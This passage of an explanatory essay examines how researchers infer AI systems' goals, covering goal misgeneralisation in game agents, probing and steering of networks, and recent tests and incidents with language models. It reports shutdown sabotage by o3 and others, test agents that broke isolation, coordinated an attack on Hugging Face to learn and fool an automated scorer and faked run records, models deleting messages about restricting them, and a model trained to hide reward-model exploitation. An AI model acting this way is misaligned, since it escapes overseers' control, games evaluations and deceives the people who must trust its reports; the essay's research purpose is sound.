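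The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic, however, predicted the most reward just to the left of the wall. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic's predictions would have expected the agent to stop there.

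It is still unclear whether moving right was the agent's goal or just a habit. A level where the agent must first go left to reach the end would help to settle this, but Langosco and colleagues report no such test.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then collected it wherever it was.

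### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The corner seems to have been the mouse's goal. Habit is a poor explanation because every maze was different and walls often blocked the direct way, so no fixed series of moves would have worked.

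In another maze, training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As with Fodor's frog, training had given the agent no reason to prefer colour to shape, so its choice must have come from something in the network or the learning algorithm.

The last game contains keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

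The agent might have been collecting keys to open chests, wrongly expecting that there would be more chests. The best way to check would be to give it plenty of keys at the start. The test came close to this, because the agent kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying. The agent was mistaken about where the keys were, but this behaviour is hard to explain unless keys themselves attracted it.

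Langosco and colleagues also applied the comparison of agents and devices to paths on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the old location of a goal came from an agent, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered. They generated these paths with simple rules instead of taking them from trained networks, so the result supports the method more than any claim about the mouse.

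### A misleading partner and a needless question

Shah and colleagues proposed a definition of goal misgeneralisation that doesn't depend on rewards. A system is *capable* of a task if tuning it to do the task well is much quicker than training it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the task its designers intended, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent that goal internally or want to pursue it.

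This makes the term very broad. Shah and colleagues include an image classifier whose training pictures showed every wolf in snow, and which classified huskies in snow as wolves. They interpret this as a misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. But the classifier has only one way of responding to a picture and doesn't adjust that response to achieve a result, so it is closer to the robot with the fixed response.

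The researchers' main example is an agent that follows a misleading partner from one coloured sphere to the next. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a capability failure.

The agent's goal may have been to follow its partner. Or it may have been trying to visit the spheres in the right order while wrongly treating its partner as an expert, much as the robot with the mistaken tray goal treats a cylinder like a cube. The agent could observe its negative rewards, but its partner had always been right in training, so it may never have learned that they could mean the partner was wrong. A partner that walked off to an empty part of the map would help to separate the two explanations, because an agent whose goal was to follow would go along, while one that was looking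 for spheres would have a reason to stay behind. Shah and colleagues tried both a misleading partner and a random one, but the scores they report don't show which explanation is right.

A similar doubt arises in a game where agents earn a point for each apple, lose one when a monster catches them, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Some agents were trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after the monsters were gone. They may have come to value shields, or they may have expected more monsters. An agent can carry at most ten shields, so one test would be to see whether an agent that already has ten still goes after another. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem.

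Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model from 2021. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of the letters in an algebraic expression and then works out the answer. Each expression had two unknown letters. Gopher then asked the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

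"Goal Misgeneralization" describes Gopher's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. A habit of asking a question after the expression would explain the behaviour just as well, because a question came next in every example. One way to test this would be to have the user volunteer that 6 is 6. Gopher would then have no reason to ask if its goal were to get a value from the user. Without such a test, the habit seems the simpler explanation.

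### Which goals training tends to produce

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are poor evidence of how often training produces the wrong goal. More recently, researchers have studied when this happens and whether anyone can predict which goal will result.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why an agent can pursue a proxy even when doing so lowers its score on some training levels. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and an agent pursuing the proxy scores 0.2 on those and 1 on the rest. Its average score is 0.992, so designers who stop training once the average is within 0.01 of the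 best possible may end up with this agent.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible, a shortfall called *regret*. A program that searches for levels with high regret would concentrate on the distinguishing ones, where the agent loses 0.8 each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's average regret is at most 0.01 on the worst mixture of levels, it is at most 0.01 on any other mixture. In their experiments on simulated grids, this training led to less goal misgeneralisation than training on random levels, though it didn't always prevent it.

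The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. The score from the camera above the workshop table doesn't meet this assumption, because a cylinder on the floor gets a full score in every layout. The designers would have to correct the score before searching for better layouts could help.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goals from its training. They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then another. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairings. Some pairings included colours and shapes that were new to the agent.

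The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in the training had required them to rank objects they had never seen together. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses between objects by the same formula that Baker and colleagues used for actions, with the scores as expected values and β equal to 1. If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* 73% of the time, *B* over *C* 73% of the time, and *A* over *C* 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest.

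Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had relied on colour. The two teams used different objects and mazes, so designers can't assume that agents will always favour the same feature. Agents trained on a second object kept some preference for features of the first, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the order of training could make a large difference.

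Brown and Young can predict many of these preferences without training the agent. They represent the agent with a few numbers for how much it values each feature, then repeatedly adjust those numbers in whichever direction would earn more reward in training. They report that this predicts the agent's choices well, even for kinds of training they hadn't used to fit the method. This is the best evidence so far that a training history can be used to predict goals as well as rule them out. But the mazes were very simple, and a workshop has many more features for a robot to value.

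### How probing and steering work

In a simple enough system, an engineer can read the goal directly. Shah and colleagues describe a program that books flights for Alice. It learns from her past choices how much weight to give to price, the number of stops and flying at night. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The program settles on 1, −5 and 2, which also fit her past choices, and books her expensive night flights. Anyone who looked at the three numbers could see what was wrong. This is much harder with a neural network, which may have millions of unlabelled weights.

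*Probing* is a way to find out what information a network carries. Suppose the designers want to know whether the arm's network registers which side of the table the tray is on. They show it thousands of scenes and record where the tray is in each one, along with the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce in response. They then train a much simpler program, called a *linear probe*, to tell left from right using only the activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each answer.

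Suppose the probe uses two activations. Their weights are 1 and −1 for "left", and −1 and 1 for "right". If a scene produces activations of 2 and 0.5, "left" scores 1.5 and "right" scores −1.5, so the probe outputs "left".

If the probe is usually right about new scenes, the activations contain information about the tray. But a picture of the table also contains that information, and a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the picture alone.

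*Steering* tests whether the network uses the information. The designers change the activations while the network is running and see whether the robot acts differently. In the example, they could add twice the weights for "right" to the activations. The activations would change from 2 and 0.5 to 0 and 2.5, and the probe's output would become "right". If the arm also starts pushing cylinders to the right, the signal probably affects its choice of push. The designers should also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter the pushes.

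Even a successful intervention wouldn't show that the researchers had found a desire, because it may have given the robot a false belief about where the tray is without changing its goal.

### The signal for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

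Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line distance and number of steps from the cheese to the point where the paths separate. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. The robot's designers should likewise consider that the twenty cylinders that didn't fall may not have been failures, if something about where they stood led the robot to pursue a different goal.

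About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. Eleven of these grids had high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these eleven grids, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the point where the paths separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%. So the eleven grids affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by indicating where the cheese is.

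They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a chosen point in one grid. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze instead of to the real cheese. This didn't work for every location. Moving the real cheese also worked better than changing the activations, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

These signals seem closer to beliefs than to representations of a goal, which is what Mini and colleagues call them. Their values change when the cheese moves, as a belief about its position should, and raising one of them makes the network act as though there were cheese in a new place. Another of the researchers' experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. The network often behaved just as it did when the maze had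 no cheese. Adding the difference did not make it pursue cheese more strongly.

A similar difference that made the network more likely to go to the top-right corner is a better candidate for a desire. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But they obtained the difference by comparing the original maze with one in which a path led further into the corner, so adding it may only make the network represent a path that isn't there. To find something more like a desire, they would need a change that leaves the network's information about the cheese and the paths unchanged but alters which of them it heads for.

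### Plans for moving boxes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent had learned to plan even though nobody had given it a program for predicting the results of its moves.

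The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. Both did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it was still planning.

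To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They changed the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the success rates for changes to each of the network's three layers, with random changes of similar size for comparison.

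| Layer | Agent's route changed | Random change | Box's route changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The signals therefore affect what the agent does. In the successful trials it still got every box onto a target, so the intervention changed its route but not its goal. This is similar to putting a lip on the edge of the workshop table, except that the obstacle is inside the agent. If an agent still reaches the same outcome after someone interferes with its plan, that outcome is more likely to be its goal.

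Probing could help the robot's designers if the robot has stopped learning and its pushes can't show whether it expects cylinders to stop in the tray. They should train the probe on cubes that land in different places, then apply it to cylinders just before each push. Nearly all cylinders end up on the floor, so a probe trained on them could learn to output "floor" whenever it detects a curved outline, whatever the robot expects. If the probe trained on cubes outputs "tray" for cylinders, that would favour the explanation that the robot is aiming for the tray and is mistaken about where cylinders stop, provided the network represents the two shapes' destinations in the same way.

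### Whose goal is it, and what if nothing turns up?

A network can also represent goals that aren't its own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the behaviour of agents moving between places on a grid. The network wasn't given the agents' destinations, but probes could identify the agents' current subgoals from its activations, with an accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network.

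Some signals that researchers connect with an agent's goals are more closely related to its next step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model navigating a grid. The best probe predicted the model's next move 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The longer predictions are less accurate, but they are better evidence about a goal because the same next move can lead to many destinations.

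Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals in a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program failed. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can implement the same goal in too many ways.

Their result is a good reason not to expect a signal found in one robot to work in another. It is weaker evidence that a particular network contains no goal, because the program was given only the raw weights, whereas the Sokoban probes used activations from a single agent in situations the researchers understood. Results can also depend on which part of a network is examined. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few components of a language model gave a much better description of its next operation than the larger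 signal to which those components contribute. The larger signal must have contained that information too, so the failure to read it there didn't show that it was missing.

None of these experiments used a physical robot. The nearest work concerns vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes steering these models towards the activations that accompany successful attempts at a task. In the steered attempts that succeeded, the activations stayed close to those of ordinary successes, while in the failures they often drifted back towards those of ordinary failures. If the designers steered the arm this way and the cylinders began to stop in the tray, the repair would be useful, but the designers still wouldn't know whether it had corrected the robot's expectation about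 rolling, changed its goal, or only made its pushes gentler.

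## The same question asked of language models

Unlike the robot arm, a *language model* (a program that generates text) can answer questions about its own behaviour. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they act. When developers run a model as an *agent*, another program carries out the commands the model writes. An observer can then compare what the model does with the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the explanation it gives afterwards.

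Training affects a language model's reasoning and explanations as well as its behaviour. Developers first train a model to predict human-written text, then to give answers that score well with human or automated judges. People often write that they don't want to die, so a model may write that it doesn't want to be switched off, whether or not it would do anything to stay on. Another model may deny having any wishes because its developers rewarded such denials. Either statement is good evidence about a model's goals only if the model would have written something different had its goals been different.

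### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed in advance to allow a shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* covered Palisade's later results under a headline about a possible "survival drive", but Palisade's researchers attribute the behaviour mostly to something like a drive to finish the task.

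The rival explanations resemble those for the falling cylinders. Staying switched on may be the model's goal, or only a means to finishing the maths. Or the model may have misunderstood which of its instructions took priority, much as the robot may be aiming for the tray but misunderstand how cylinders roll.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to separate these explanations by running the model Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test.

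| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear instruction that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

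The researchers counted any other action as a failure, even an attempt to save the answers first, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

The last two rows are the best evidence about motive. If the model's goal were to stay on, it should have resisted both when threatened with deletion and after finishing the maths. If staying on was a means to finishing the maths, the model had no reason to resist once it had submitted its answers. This is the same test as releasing cubes by hand to see whether the robot still drops cylinders to get them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

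The model's written reasoning fits this account. Whenever Gemini did not comply immediately despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle. The researchers conclude that the instructions were ambiguous and that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for survival.

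One reader disputed that the instructions were ambiguous, imagining someone who takes a maths quiz after being told to let go of the pen if anybody tries to take it. We wouldn't expect that person to hide the pen. Palisade also tried stricter wording, which reduced resistance in most models but didn't end it. According to Live Science, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. When Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than the wording they had written. If such small differences in wording matter this much, a mild preference for survival would be very hard to detect.

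A commenter objected that the result is worrying even if the model only wanted to finish its task. Staying on helps with almost any task, so a model with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown. Writers on AI safety call this *instrumental convergence*. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed the model's reason to stay on but didn't remove it. One of the researchers replied that the model may have worked out that this shutdown would stop this task, or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results, so the test was no longer evidence for the second. The commenter answered that no general tendency is necessary, because a model that thinks harder will notice that shutdown interferes with more and more tasks.

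They hardly disagree about what Gemini did, but whether a model stays on to finish its task or to survive still matters for predicting what it will do. A model that stays on only to finish its task will let someone switch it off afterwards, as all three models did. But if its task never ends, it may behave exactly like a model whose goal is to survive.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

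In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a given software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a *flag*. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of an oversight by the test's developers.

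According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside investigators, had first guessed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, and she explains why this was wrong in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026).

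OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were worried about. As with the mistaken tray goal, their behaviour makes sense only if they held a false belief. An observer who assumed that they knew how the scoring worked would have ruled out a passing score as their goal, because they could already get one by submitting the flag.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. A language model sorted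 the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

The agents' actions support METR's conclusion independently of these counts. Agents put a great deal of work into faking the records of what they had done, which would have been pointless if they had only wanted the flags. They apparently didn't try to disguise their reasoning, and seemed not to expect the scorer to read it. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. If the agents weren't writing for a judge, their reasoning is better evidence of their motives than their answers to an investigator's questions would be. The records of their actions were less reliable than usual, because about 7% contained at least one faked command and METR may have missed others.

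Ambiguous instructions explain much less here than in the shutdown tests. In the 10 to 30 records METR checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and METR found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of it. At least one agent refused to take part. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue, because its task was impossible and the other agents were taking part.

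Some agents also volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs, to gain information for the others. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang groups several behaviours as preservation-oriented, from models resisting changes to their own preferences to models protecting other models from shutdown. The volunteers don't fit easily into this grouping, because they put their own runs at risk to help others. Their behaviour is only limited evidence against a strong survival drive, because ending a run leaves the underlying model intact, and one agent reasoned that its own chance of success was already close to zero.

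METR could not run the main model involved, so it couldn't test whether the same agents would still attack if told that no scorer would read their records. Its conclusion about their motives depends on what the agents wrote and did during one incident.

### Anecdotes and controls

A year before the incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticised the way researchers study *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace's team reviewed film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs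 copied ones his trainers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has repeated some of the same mistakes. It relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in terms that imply human motives. An observer in the workshop who reported one spectacular fall without testing any cubes would be relying on an anecdote without a control. Calling the push "an act of defiance" would imply a human motive.

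Some researchers reply that controls matter less when the purpose is to find faults. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, a single violation refutes the claim, whatever caused it. This is right, but the violation doesn't reveal the model's motive. It is also much weaker evidence that the behaviour is common if someone tried thousands of prompts before finding it. A researcher from Palisade acknowledged that the amount of searching matters, and added that the group had found shutdown resistance in about the second thing it tried.

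The Hugging Face attack is more than an anecdote in that hundreds of agents took part and nobody had designed the test to provoke it, but it had no control condition. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* warns that even purpose-built tests often contain conflicting instructions or hints, so investigators may discover the effects of those instead of the model's motives.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his co-authors were also based, have since run a much larger study with controls. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated situations. In one kind of situation, a model could delete messages that suggested restricting it. The researchers randomly varied 12 features of the situations across more than 600,000 runs. They classed six features as strategic, including whether humans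 were monitoring the model and whether its aims conflicted with theirs, because these should matter to a model pursuing its own goal. The other six included the date on which the scenario was set and an explicit instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of.

Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour overall, and between 30% and 70% for most individual models. The two largest effects came from a conflict with the humans' aims and an explicit aim in the instructions, each of which multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. If a model would otherwise delete the messages in 10% of runs, either one alone would raise the rate to about 14%.

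The AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which summarises the study, concludes that the models act to some extent as if they are pursuing goals at odds with those of human users. It adds that the even split depends partly on which features the researchers chose, and that a conflict may increase deletions only by making the opportunity to delete more noticeable. When the instructions state an aim explicitly, a model that pursues it too zealously may not be acting on a goal of its own. The study found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to conflicts, but strategic features as a whole didn't become more important as models improved.

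### Preferences that can be put in order

Another approach is to ask a model about many outcomes and see whether its answers fit together. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* has no consistent ranking. If its choices contain few such cycles, a researcher can give each outcome *x* an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², which allows for some randomness in the answers. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

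P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer cycles and that their choices fitted such utilities better. They concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

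The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Some models often pick whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and, when a model's choice changed with the order, treated the model as indifferent between the two options. That is reasonable if the model is indifferent, but a model with no preferences at all could produce the same pattern. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed considerably with the questions' format.

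*Stated Values, Revealed Habits* suggests thinking of a model's tendencies as habits, since words like "preferences" and "values" can mislead. This view fits the models' sensitivity to format. A consistent ranking doesn't refute it, because people's preferences are fairly orderly, and a model that had learned to answer as people do would give fairly orderly answers too. A model also gives up nothing by choosing option A in a questionnaire, and its choice doesn't bring about any outcome. To show that the answer reflects a goal, researchers would have to put the model in a situation where it could bring about the outcome it ranked higher, and then change what it had to do to achieve it.

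### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If a model has an unintended goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues test for this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by dividing a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

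They call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's *incoherence*.

Suppose the robot should move each cylinder 30 centimetres. If it always moves them 80, its bias is 50 and its variance is zero, so its incoherence is 0. If it moves half of them 10 centimetres and the other half 50, the average is right and the variance is 400, so its incoherence is 1. If it moves half of them 60 centimetres and the other half 100, the squared bias is 2,500 and the variance is 400. Its incoherence is then 400/2,900, or about 0.14, which means most of the error is systematic.

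Hägele and colleagues report that incoherence tends to rise as models spend longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably on hard ones. The researchers infer that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence alone can't show whether a robot has a goal. A robot with the fixed response makes the same error every time, so its incoherence is low although it isn't pursuing anything. A robot with the floor goal may push cylinders around the left side of a raised lip on some trials and the right side on others. Its movements would look scattered, but the cylinders would always end up on the floor. An observer therefore has to calculate incoherence for outcomes, and even then either a goal or a fixed response could produce a low value.

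The Hugging Face attack also shows that errors on a long task can be consistent. Hundreds of agents worked for several days towards much the same unintended result. They were sharing plans, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had arrived at the same aim independently.

### When a model explains itself

Even if a model's errors are consistent, researchers still have to find out what causes them. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson compared models' explanations with what happened when the researchers changed the situation. In one test, a company asks the model Kimi K2.5 to make an email to investors as persuasive as possible. The company's files include a legal review revealing that its main client uses the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the review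 with a mundane document.

The model's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation. Removing the ethical content reduced the warning rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several concerns together reduced it to about 3%. So the model seems to have had several motives, with ethical concern the strongest.

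The model added warnings in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 23% when it was going to a regulator and 29% when it was going to a reporter. A model motivated only by ethics should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake mattered too. The model's own explanations were a poor guide to its motives, because it endorsed many at once and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect.

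The experimenters can also misjudge the effects of their changes. Removing the ethical content from a legal review may make the whole review seem less serious, just as adding a lip to the workshop table may hide the edge from the robot's camera. Aditya and Gerson recognise this problem and recommend checking each conclusion by several methods.

Models may also explain the same action differently depending on who appears to have done it. In another test from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut by reading a file that contained a secret number. When the researchers asked whether this was legitimate, the model said yes 80% of the time if the question continued its own run, but never if it was judging a record of the run from outside. The researchers call this rationalisation. One reader thinks the result casts doubt on the whole idea that the model has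 motives, because each context produces different reasoning.

That conclusion seems too strong. People also excuse in themselves what they condemn in others, and we don't infer that they had no motive. But because the model's answers change, we can't take either one as a report of what led it to open the file. Researchers could still find out whether it would have opened the file if the task had been easier, or if a correct answer had earned no reward.

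In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes a more ambitious solution, which is for researchers to build a *thought log*, a running record of what an AI system believes, desires and intends. A model's written reasoning resembles such a log, but it may leave out or misdescribe what produces the behaviour. Probes of the model's activations could supply some of what is missing, but as with the maze network, it would be hard to tell a signal for a goal from a signal for a belief.

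### Finding a goal that someone has planted

These methods are hard to test when nobody knows the model's true goal. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model to have a known goal. They gave it documents about supposed flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so.

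The model went on to exploit other flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting. This is good evidence that it had a goal, because a model aiming for high scores would use any flaw it knew of, while a collection of separate habits would have covered only the flaws it had practised on.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams searched the data and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They also found ways round the model's training in secrecy, for example by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where it was more likely to mention the flaws than when writing as the assistant.

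A success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but the task would probably be harder in practice. The training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain English. There would be no such documents for a goal that emerged by accident, like the robot's floor goal. The teams also knew there was something to find.

### Libraries, librarians and evolved creatures

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that a language model could want anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into a view they call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and whatever they write gets its meaning from the people who wrote their training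 text.

Language models often write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is no objection. A simple program could take a sentence about Shakespeare and replace his name with another at random. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words and grammar come from human writers, and the program reliably preserves them.

New names are a harder case. Suppose a user asks a model to invent and name an animal, and the model makes up a word and uses it consistently for that animal. No earlier writer used the word for this animal, so the training text can't explain what the word refers to. If the model intended to use the word for the animal, that would easily explain the reference, and the model would be more like a librarian than a library. Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists can accept this explanation, because on their view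 a system has an intention if attributing one explains its behaviour well. They add that having an intention in this sense requires neither consciousness nor any particular state inside the model.

A defender of the library view might answer that the user, who asked for the name, supplies the intention. Even if that answer fails, an intention to use a word consistently is little evidence of whether a model wants to survive or to deceive anyone. Goldstein and Lederman address the broader question in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, again as interpretationists. An interpretationist has to compare candidate desires by how well they explain what a model does. In the shutdown tests, a desire to carry out the user's instructions explains more than a desire to survive, because it explains why the models complied when the instructions were clear.

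The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. His *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from those of digital systems. An animal's drives stay much the same across situations and belong to a self that the animal tries to preserve. A digital system, he argues, has only narrow, context-dependent targets that somebody has programmed into it. He also thinks language models only appear to deceive. A moth with deceptive markings needn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread if the deception works, whereas a language model gains nothing comparable from deceiving a user.

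The evidence supports part of this. Models' behaviour changes with the wording of their instructions, and many stopped resisting shutdown once someone told them clearly what took priority. An animal struggling to stay alive can't be talked out of it so easily. But Boudry's claim that these systems want nothing beyond what someone has programmed into them is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody programmed the agents to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Several of Boudry's readers raised similar objections, and some cited the attack.

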